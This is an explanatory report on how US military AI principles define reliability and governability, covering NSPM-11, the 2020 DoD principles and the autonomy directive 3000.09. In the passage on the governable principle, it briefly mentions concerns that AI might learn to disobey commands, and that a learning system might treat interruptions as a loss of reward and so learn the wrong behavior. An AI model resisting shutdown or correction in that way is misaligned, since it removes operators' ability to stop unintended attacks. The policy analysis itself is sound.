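# Reliability and governability in the military AI principles of the United States, NATO and China

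## What do militaries mean by reliable and governable AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, navigate drones and, in some weapons, pick out targets. The United States, the NATO alliance and China all say publicly that such systems should be dependable and stay under human control. Their texts share a few recurring terms, such as "reliable", "governable" and "controllable", but the three may not mean the same things by them.

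The US Defense Department, which the US government has also called the Department of War since 2025, runs the American armed forces. NATO is an alliance of 32 North American and European states that have promised to defend one another. The individual members own nearly all of the weapons. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military, and it formally serves the Chinese Communist Party rather than the state.

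### The basic terms

The shortest official definitions are recent. They come from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order of 5 June 2026 on AI in defence and intelligence, which remains in force. Section 6 covers four qualities. Imagine a drone whose camera software looks for tanks in a desert:

- **Reliability** is the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The software finds the tanks in the desert daylight for which its makers built it.
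- **Robustness** is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The software still finds tanks in snow.
- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Developers can make the software look for rocket launchers instead, and it does.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it. An operator notices that the software is marking tractors as tanks, and can fix that.

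Governability is an older term, and NSPM-11 does not use it. The Defense Department adopted it in February 2020 as one of five ethical principles for AI and repeated it in its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A governable system lets people detect and avoid unintended consequences, and disengage or deactivate the system if it behaves in a way they did not intend. NATO's 2021 AI strategy uses nearly the same wording and adds a call for "appropriate human-machine interaction". Controllability overlaps with governability, but people can correct a system without switching it off, whereas governability specifically requires that they be able to switch it off. Translators also use "controllable" for the Chinese word *kekong* (可控), which has other meanings as well.

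The Defense Department used some of these words for years without standard definitions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, urged the department to adopt terms from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, whose framework for AI risk was still a draft. Under that proposal, "governable" would have become a version of the agency's term "safe". This would have lost part of the meaning of "governable", since a machine can be safe in ordinary use and still have no off switch.

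### How the qualities come apart

A homing missile is reliable but ungovernable if it hits its target nearly every time and has no radio link through which anyone could call it back. Software that suggests targets on an analyst's screen and gets one in five wrong is unreliable, but it is still governable because the analyst can close it.

Governability also depends on things outside the machine, above all time and communications. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have a working stop button, but the engagement can be over before the operator understands what is happening. If a drone is beyond radio range, the operator cannot send it a stop command. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the radio link as the shared weakness of today's drones, because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it, and most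 drones then crash or drift off course. The paper proposes more autonomy on board. That would make the drone more robust, but it would also leave the drone operating where an operator cannot intervene.

### Working when ordered, and not acting when not ordered

"Perform as required" covers two requirements that nuclear weapons engineers have long treated separately. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories named its documentary about the history of nuclear weapons safety, *Always/Never*, after these two requirements.

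Those engineers tend to use the word "reliability" only for the first half. *Risky Business*, an explainer from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, defines a weapon's reliability as the likelihood that it produces its explosive yield when it is supposed to. Assessors score this from 0 to 1 and often require 0.9 or above. The score does not measure the chance of an accidental detonation.

An AI weapon must meet two separate requirements. It must work when someone with authority orders it to, and it must not act without such an order. An attack that no authorized person intended is an *unordered engagement*. The US directive's term, "unintended engagement", is slightly wider because it also covers civilian harm beyond what the law of war and the commander's orders allow. A weapon that never fired would meet the second requirement but be useless. The Defense Department rules out that solution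 in its definition of failure. Under that definition, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", which specifically excludes doing so by never engaging targets.

### Why the conditions matter

Suppose a classifier, the part of a system that sorts what its sensors pick up, makes errors on 1% of contacts in trials but 10% in fog. Over 10,000 contacts, the same software would make 100 errors under trial conditions and 1,000 in fog. If a fifth of the contacts came in fog and the rest under trial conditions, it would make 280. A claim that the classifier is "99% reliable" is therefore incomplete without saying where and when, as the phrase "under given conditions" in the definition requires.

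The classifier's errors are also of two kinds, missed hostile contacts and false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 contacts are hostile, and the classifier is equally likely to misjudge hostile and harmless ones. In clear weather, with an error rate of 1%, it flags 99 of the hostile contacts and misses one. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so half of its alarms are false. In fog, with an error rate of 10%, it misses 10 hostile contacts and raises 990 false alarms, so 11 of every 12 alarms are false. The misses are failures to work when ordered. If the weapon fires on its own alarms, the false alarms result in unordered engagements.

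A stricter threshold for raising an alarm means fewer false alarms but more misses. Setting the threshold requires judging which failure is worse, and two militaries with identical software could reasonably set it differently.

### Being right once and being right every time

A single error rate can also make a system look more reliable than it is when the system has to be right repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in general-purpose AI models. The team, from Google, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The team then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers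 right if it tried each of the four variants in a family four times. On that measure the five averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%.

If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time, so the mistakes must cluster. Averaged over all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Failure on one version of a question only weakly predicted failure on the other three, so testing a model on one version would have revealed rather little about the others.

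About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Partly hidden objects were a recurring cause. Longer reasoning helped much less with these errors than with mathematics. With one of Google's models, it raised the all-16 score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks. Finding and counting partly hidden objects is close to what a targeting system has to do. However, the test is not a good estimate of a weapon's error rate, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, and military classifiers are often specialized software that works with other sensors. Individual human testers got about 91% of the families' original questions right.

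### Test and evaluation

Militaries try to establish in advance whether a system works as required through trials and analysis, known as test and evaluation. American practice has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check a design against its specification. In operational testing, the kind of troops who will use the system try it out in realistic conditions. Two related terms are verification, which means checking whether the system was built to its specification, and validation, which means checking whether it does the job. For autonomous weapons, the Defense Department wants realistic testing to include an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.

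Some claims about reliability take far more trials to establish than others. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon works at least nine times in ten, testers need 29 trials in a row without a failure. To show with the same confidence that it attacks without orders on fewer than one occasion in a thousand, they need about 3,000 clean trials. It is therefore usually harder to demonstrate that a weapon won't attack without orders than that it works when used. Even 3,000 trials provide little evidence of how the weapon will behave in fog if the testers held them all in sunshine.

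Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, told MIT News that engineers could exhaustively test the simpler electromechanical systems of the past but cannot do so once a system contains much software. According to Leveson, accidents increasingly come from unsafe interactions among components that each meet their requirements. If she is right, a military could certify every part of a weapon as reliable and still field an unsafe weapon.

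### Levels of weapon autonomy

How much harm a classifier's error can do depends on the checks between the error and the weapon firing. The 2023 directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. NSPM-11 ordered the directive updated within 90 days, by early September 2026, but the January 2023 text is still the latest published version.

| US term | Who selects the target | The operator's role after activation | Common name |
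|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks individual targets or a specific group | Varies; with a "fire and forget" missile, none | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can watch, override and end an engagement | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | None needed | Human out of the loop |

The directive treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, and the common names match its categories only approximately. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on the definition of a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. A drone programmed to hit any tank of a certain model in a certain valley is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the model, the valley and the hour. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous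 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article from the summer of 2026, describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

Weapons that arguably meet the US definition of autonomy have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which detects and attacks enemy radar emitters, dates from the early 1990s. Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous depends on policy as well as engineering. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, so in practice they work as semi-autonomous weapons.

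Accounts differ on how autonomous Russia's V2U drone is. Just Security relays reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator, and Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous. CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, though the same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. The disagreement is partly about how much a machine must do to count as autonomous. CSIS means a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The US definition is much less demanding, and a simple radar seeker can meet it. CSIS would also extend the definition to command software that selects targets and directs other weapons to strike them.

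The American standard for all of these weapons is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no formal definition. The United States explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level changes with the setting. The standard does not require anyone to be in constant control of the weapon.

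In the fog example, 990 false alarms on an analyst's screen are a nuisance if the analyst catches them. If a weapon fires on its own alarms, they become 990 attacks that nobody ordered, possibly on the forces of a country that was not yet at war. That country has an obvious interest in its rival's weapons not firing without orders, but much less reason to want them to work every time they are ordered to. Do rivals want the same thing from their machines, and does each gain if the other has it?

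## What do the US Defense Department's AI principles require?

Since February 2020, the Defense Department has had five ethical principles for AI, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Each principle is a single sentence with no numbers, so much of the meaning comes from the study behind the principles and the orders that followed them. In 2026 the defense secretary and the president each issued new orders on military AI that do not mention the principles.

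### From a staff revolt to a policy

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a military effort to use AI to identify suspected militants, and Google decided not to renew the contract. According to *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019), the Defense Department needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more refusals, so Defense Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to propose ethical principles. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired the board.

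The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months on the study behind its main report, *AI Principles*, published on 31 October 2019. According to the report, the board held two public listening sessions and three expert round tables. It also tested the draft principles in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise with realistic scenarios. More than 100 experts contributed, and the public sent in almost 200 pages of comments.

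The board acknowledged that the law of war already applies to weapons that use AI, but it wanted separate principles because AI in practice was often brittle and the norms for using it were unsettled. It compared AI with bridge building before civil engineering became a discipline, when people built first and learned from the accidents. It wanted the norms to be debated before a military accident happened.

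The board could only advise. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles on 21 February 2020, after the department's lawyers had reworded them.

| Principle | What the department adopted | What the board had proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | People are also responsible for "outcomes"; no mention of "care" |
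| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Steps to avoid bias that would inadvertently harm people |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods and data sources are open to audit | Only "technical experts" need that understanding |
| Reliable | AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them | "Domain of use" instead of "uses"; "robustness" instead of "effectiveness" |
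| Governable | AI does its job, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate misbehaving systems | "Human or automated" shutdown; explicit mention of "escalatory" behavior |

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the board's version. According to the Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), he pointed to traceability, where the department had gone further than the board. In other places the department promised less. It left out the word "outcomes", so it is unclear who answers for a bad result when people developed, deployed and used the system properly.

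Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles on 26 May 2021 in a memo titled *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. The principles apply to all the department's AI, "of any scale", from payroll software to autonomous weapons.

### The reliable principle, clause by clause

The principle first requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses". For the drone that looks for tanks in the desert, a good definition would cover the terrain and the light as well as the target. The board's phrase, "domain of use", suggested including such conditions. "Uses" is looser, and a project could perhaps satisfy it by writing down "finding tanks". A unit could then take the drone to a snowy forest and still comply with the stated use, even though the testers had never tried the drone in those conditions.

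The principle also requires "testing and assurance" for safety, security and effectiveness. It sets no pass mark, so a project team cannot use it to decide whether a 10% error rate in fog is acceptable. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board suggested that testing should become stricter as the stakes rise. Software that puts nobody's life, well-being or property at risk might need little or no assurance. The board also recommended that the department develop reliability benchmarks, including comparisons with human performance, but the principle includes none.

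The testing must also continue across the "entire life-cycle" because AI systems change after delivery. A system that learns while in service would have to check itself as it runs, and the board warned that this could complicate the reviews that weapons must pass. A "frozen" model, which stops learning before deployment, is easier to verify. But if engineers retrain it on new data, the result is a new model, and the earlier test results may no longer apply.

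The board doubted that the department could fully meet this requirement for every system. Traditional methods were not enough for AI that keeps learning, partly because it is hard to define where such a system will operate. Software that makes predictions may have no known right answers to compare its output with. When several AI systems feed into one another, they can interact in so many ways that adequate testing "may in fact be impossible". Leveson makes a similar point about accidents among components that each work properly. The board mostly recommended research, simulation and careful records of the designers' assumptions.

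It also matters that the lawyers replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness", because an effective system need not keep working when conditions change. The board wanted robustness only within the system's domain, so neither version would require the desert drone to cope with snow. The board's version would require it to cope with a sandstorm, but the adopted version does so only if the stated use includes sandstorms.

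### The governable principle, clause by clause

The board expected AI systems to fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It considered governability crucial once a system leaves the conditions it was built for. The reliable principle also stops offering any assurance at that point.

The wording changed twice. An early draft called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior". Klare reports that some board members thought this left too much to chance, and the board's final text required a capacity for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* described the result as a strong call for the ability to shut systems off. The department then deleted "human or automated" and "escalatory or other", and changed "harm or disruption"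 to "consequences". The adopted text is close to the early draft that those members had found too weak.

The board's text never guaranteed a human off switch, because the phrase "human or automated" would have allowed an automatic cut-out. Deleting that phrase, which the Air Force Times article flagged as potentially contentious, therefore did not remove such a guarantee. The adopted sentence doesn't specify who or what does the disengaging, so an automatic cut-out probably satisfies it too. Shanahan explained in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system.

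Deleting "escalatory" may matter more between rival states. The board worried about a military "flash crash", in which two sides' AI systems provoke each other before anyone intervenes, much as trading programs can cause a sudden market collapse by reacting to one another. The phrase "unintended behavior" still covers such escalation, but designers no longer have a specific instruction to look for it.

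The board also considered whether the department should be able to disable every AI system completely, but did not go that far. It explained in a footnote that the department might already use ordinary weapons that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". In the same footnote, it called fears of AI learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable". The adopted principle has no exception for weapons in flight, so read literally, it would require a recall link for an AI-guided missile. The footnote suggests that the drafters did not intend this.

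The Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit, had urged the board to go further and require autonomous systems to deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators, but the board did not include this requirement. It would have prohibited drones that continue a mission after jamming cuts their radio link, a capability CSIS now recommends.

The principle also requires the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", which is probably harder to build than an off switch. The board accepted that cost and the speed of events prevent people from watching every system all the time, so it wanted systems to monitor themselves. Designers should list in advance the ways a system could fail, such as an enemy feeding it false inputs or miscommunication between the system and its crew. In high-risk uses, the system should detect when it lacks knowledge or has left its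 intended conditions, and could then ask a person for guidance or stop. The desert drone would have to detect that snow is unfamiliar, which it will not do if its classifier gives wrong answers with high confidence.

Operators can shut down a system only after it has shown unintended behavior, and with a weapon that behavior may be an attack nobody ordered. Deactivation can then prevent a second such attack, but only detection and avoidance could have prevented the first. Interrupting a machine that is still learning may also teach it the wrong behavior if it learns by pursuing rewards and the interruption reduces them. The board cited 2016 work by the researchers Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning systems can behave optimally despite interruptions.

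Finally, a governable system must still "fulfill" its intended functions, so a weapon that never fires would not qualify.

### How the department planned to carry them out

Hicks's 2021 memo turned the principles into a program called Responsible AI, with six areas of work, or "tenets":

- governance and oversight
- the trust of the troops who use the systems
- the product's life cycle, from design through purchase to use
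- the formal requirements that a system has to meet
- cooperation with industry, universities and allies
- the workforce

The work on trust relates most closely to reliability. It called for a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of algorithm confidence, and user feedback. The work on requirements could have had the most effect, because it would add the principles to the requirements a system must meet before the department fields it.

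Hicks gave a working council 150 days to produce a detailed plan. The plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, appeared in June 2022, about eight months after the deadline. It contained 64 lines of effort, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced Shanahan's center in 2022, would provide guidance, and the armed services and defense agencies would do most of the work. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) reported that officials in each service and agency had a year to submit examples of good practice, ways their systems had failed, and steps they were taking to reduce the risks.

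In November 2023 the CDAO released a Responsible AI toolkit, a voluntary process for project teams to check their work against the principles. It later worked on another toolkit for generative AI, according to the account of the GAO report in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

### What stands in December 2026

| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board proposal | 31 October 2019 | Advice only; never binding |
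| Five ethical principles | 21 February 2020 | Not withdrawn; GAO still counts them as guidance |
| Hicks's memo on Responsible AI | 26 May 2021 | Same |
| Strategy and Implementation Pathway | June 2022 | Same |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) | October 2024 | Repealed on 5 June 2026 |
| Department AI strategy memo | 9 January 2026 | In force |
| NSPM-11 | 5 June 2026 | In force |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, whose main theme is speed, on 9 January 2026. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. In that sense, an imperfectly aligned system sometimes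 behaves in unintended ways, and the governable principle exists to deal with such behavior.

Hegseth's memo uses "Responsible AI" mainly to refer to what suppliers may build into their models, whereas Hicks used it mainly to refer to the department's duties to its troops and the public, such as testing and oversight. Under the memo, the department must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, or models whose usage policies could limit lawful military applications. Its contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use".

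The memo's list of "blockers" that the department should remove does not include responsible AI or ethical considerations, although Defense One (2026) read it as doing so. The list does include "test and evaluation and certification", to the extent that these delay rapid experimentation and fielding. This affects the reliable principle more directly than listing ethical considerations would, since testing is most of what the principle requires. Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The 2020 principles are department policy rather than law, so the board could apparently waive a testing rule based only on them.

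President Trump's NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that followed in June, organizes its policy under four pillars. "Adoption" means removing barriers and giving national security staff the most advanced models without delay. "Adaptation" means customizing commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers. "Assurance" requires all adopted AI to be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to be rigorously tested. "Accountability" bars the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties.

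The qualities listed in the assurance pillar are in some ways stricter than those in the 2020 text. The pillar restores robustness, which the lawyers had removed, and extends it beyond the intended conditions. But it does not explicitly require an off switch, since controllability does not have to include deactivation.

The same pillar also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Trump issued this rule after a dispute between the department and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. The rule does not affect operators' ability to stop a system, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault in a deployed model cannot shut the model down or release a major fix until the government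 agrees.

### Assurance or removal of safeguards?

NSPM-11 also repealed NSM-25, President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* presents the new policy as assurance that troops get AI they can rely on when it matters most and that a clear chain of command remains accountable for its use. It says NSM-25 was outdated, imposed "ideological mandates" and left the forces dependent on single vendors.

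In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says that NSPM-11 removes safeguards. A framework published with NSM-25 prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 has no equivalent. Small Wars Journal (2026) is less critical, saying that the new memorandum keeps the language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops several layers of review before deployment.

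The two readings mostly concern different parts of the policy. The White House emphasizes the qualities that AI must have, while EPIC emphasizes the procedures that used to check for them. EPIC is mainly concerned with privacy and civil rights, but the loss of review also matters for weapons, because an order that AI be reliable does little until someone decides how to test for reliability. NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard test methods for review. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see how strict they are. For now, the text better supports the claim that safeguards have been removed than the claim that equally demanding ones have replaced them.

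The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the policy as an attempt to manage dependence on private companies whose technology the government cannot replicate, and as "neither deregulation nor acceleration." This explains the supplier clause better than the other two readings do, because to a commander, a model that its maker can switch off in wartime is unreliable, however few mistakes it makes.

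### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

Neither Hegseth's memo nor NSPM-11 names the five principles, so neither withdraws nor reaffirms them. The department's web article announcing them, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, now carries a notice that it belongs to a "historical collection" and may be outdated. This is a general warning about old web pages, so it is weak evidence of a withdrawal. The GAO report is better evidence that the principles remain in effect. GAO reviewed the department's guidance after both 2026 orders and still defined Responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles.

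The principles could still change without an announcement. Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the January memo, and Trump ordered agencies to make their guidance consistent with NSPM-11.

Even before 2026, the principles had limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the 2021 memo is "not a department instruction" but something the department "has signaled that should be implemented" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The principles have a firmer basis for weapons because Directive 3000.09, a more formal order than the memo, repeats them. That could change when the rewrite that Trump ordered appears.

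## How does the US autonomy directive apply the principles to weapons?

Directive 3000.09 sets design rules, tests and approvals for weapons that can perform some functions without an operator. Its stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the first version on 21 November 2012, more than seven years before the department adopted AI principles. Hicks signed the latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023.

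The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including non-lethal ones, from design to use. It does not cover cyber operations, mines, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator steers to the target, such as wire-guided missiles. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably include software that only suggests targets to an analyst. If so, a unit could take its target list from AI and strike with ordinary missiles without the AI coming under the directive.

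### What a weapon must be able to do

The directive requires weapons to work as expected even against an adaptive enemy, and its definition of "failure" includes failures caused by enemy action. The listed causes include jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", as well as coding errors and operator mistakes. If the desert drone attacks inflatable tanks that the enemy set out as decoys, it has failed, even if its software followed the specification.

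The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends the drone to attack tanks in one valley before 2 p.m. If it hasn't finished by then, it must stop unless it gets more input, and if jamming prevents that, it must stop. This partly solves the problem of missiles that nobody can call back, since a weapon that stops by itself needs no radio link to do so.

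The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) limited only the time of an engagement, and the 2023 version added a limit on its area. These limits restrict when and where a drone can make a mistake, but they do not prevent the mistake. For example, a drone could misidentify a tractor as a tank while operating within the permitted time and area.

For weapons that use AI, the directive restores robustness, which the department's lawyers removed from the 2020 principles. The armed services must make these weapons resilient in real-world settings and against attempts to fool them. Testers then check that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the designers still decide how much variation the weapon must handle.

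The directive also requires the operator's controls to make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. The controls must report the system's status and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This is close to the governable principle, but a procedure for switching off a launcher could meet the requirement even if nobody can recall a missile already in the air. Only operator-supervised weapons must, by definition, let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

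The testing rules apply no matter how the department buys the weapon. Testers have to look for emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which may appear only when a weapon operates in a complicated environment. They also have to check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

The rules for these later tests describe a weapon as a set of operating states. The desert drone might have four: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. A "state transition matrix" records which state can follow which. Suppose the drone can attack only after tracking, and the operator confirms the target during tracking. An update that lets the drone go straight from searching to attacking would remove the operator's check. The update might leave the software for each state unchanged, in which case tests of the separate states would not reveal the problem. For this reason, changes to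 the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. The 2012 version required tests of every new or revised state, whereas the 2023 version leaves more of these testing decisions to the director of operational test and evaluation.

The 2023 version also requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This requirement is a form of controllability, and it conflicts somewhat with the rules on retesting, because every correction is a change to the weapon. A unit whose drones keep attacking tractors would want a fix the same day, but thorough tests may take much longer.

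The directive doesn't quantify these requirements. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and unintended engagements must fall to "acceptable levels". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. Before development, reviewers check that the planned testing is strict enough for the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon that jams radios could therefore pass with less evidence than one that fires missiles.

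### The two senior reviews

Unless an autonomous weapon belongs to one of a few exempt categories, three senior officials have to approve it before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
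| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
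| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Use of the weapon's AI will be consistent with them |

The service that wants the weapon sends its request to the under secretary for policy. A working group with members from the testing, legal, AI and other offices supports the review. The department may not develop or field the weapon unless all three officials agree.

Early research needs no approval, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or, for the largest programs, an equivalent milestone. Experiments and exercises do not count as fielding, but using a prototype in real operations does.

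An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those the officials considered. Sending the desert drone to a snowy forest could require a new review, depending on how someone interprets "substantially".

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
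- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels, an exemption added in 2023
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's rules on design and testing. The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select equipment, such as incoming missiles, as targets. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons designed to select people as targets, but they must go through senior review.

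The 2012 version explicitly required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets for itself if the platform lost contact with its operators. The 2023 version dropped this rule. The change probably matters less than it seems, because a drone built to start choosing its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review. However, designers no longer have a specific instruction to prevent a semi-autonomous weapon from doing this.

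In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in them. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version dropped this exception, although other parts of the directive still require a legal review. A waiver also leaves the general design and testing rules in place. The directive does not define an urgent need, set an end date for waivers or require the department to publish them.

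### Not a ban, and not a "human in the loop" rule

The directive sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. Contrary to a common belief, it does not ban these weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. The phrase does not appear in the directive.

People can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. In the first review, the officials look for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander who studies a valley, confirms that no civilians are there and sends in a drone for one hour has exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the drone attacks.

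The belief has some basis. The exemptions mostly cover defensive weapons, so an autonomous weapon that attacks with lethal force needs the senior approvals or a waiver. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and it knows of no reports to the contrary. But the department has not directly said it is not deploying them, and the three officials could approve one without a policy change.

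### Human Rights Watch's criticisms

Careful readers have misunderstood the directive too. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic assessed the first version in their *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). They welcomed the directive as a positive step, interpreted it as in effect a temporary moratorium on lethal, fully autonomous weapons, and thought it recognized the need for a human in the loop.

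The review also criticized the directive's ambiguous terms and doubted that the required tests were feasible. It noted that senior officials could waive the restrictions and that the directive did not apply to other agencies, such as the CIA. It also described the directive as voluntary self-restraint, which might not last if other countries began to deploy such weapons.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman defended the American approach in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argued that weapons would become autonomous gradually, so a ban would have no clear line to enforce, and that a ban might also rule out weapons that harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. They wanted governments to develop standards step by step, through the kind of legal reviews and testing that the directive requires. The US government similarly defends the vagueness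 of "appropriate" by arguing that a single fixed rule would not suit every setting.

The defenders have a good case for flexibility, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about waivers, which the 2023 version made easier to request. The doubts about testing also remain, and the Defense Innovation Board later shared some of them. The events of 2026 support the point about voluntary restraint, since a presidential order was enough to reopen the directive.

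### The tanks that scattered

Just Security's example of a drone swarm shows how much can depend on one definition. A brigade launches the swarm at a tank formation that a person has selected, 20 minutes after the formation was sighted. A swarm built only for such attacks is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, but in this example the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives.

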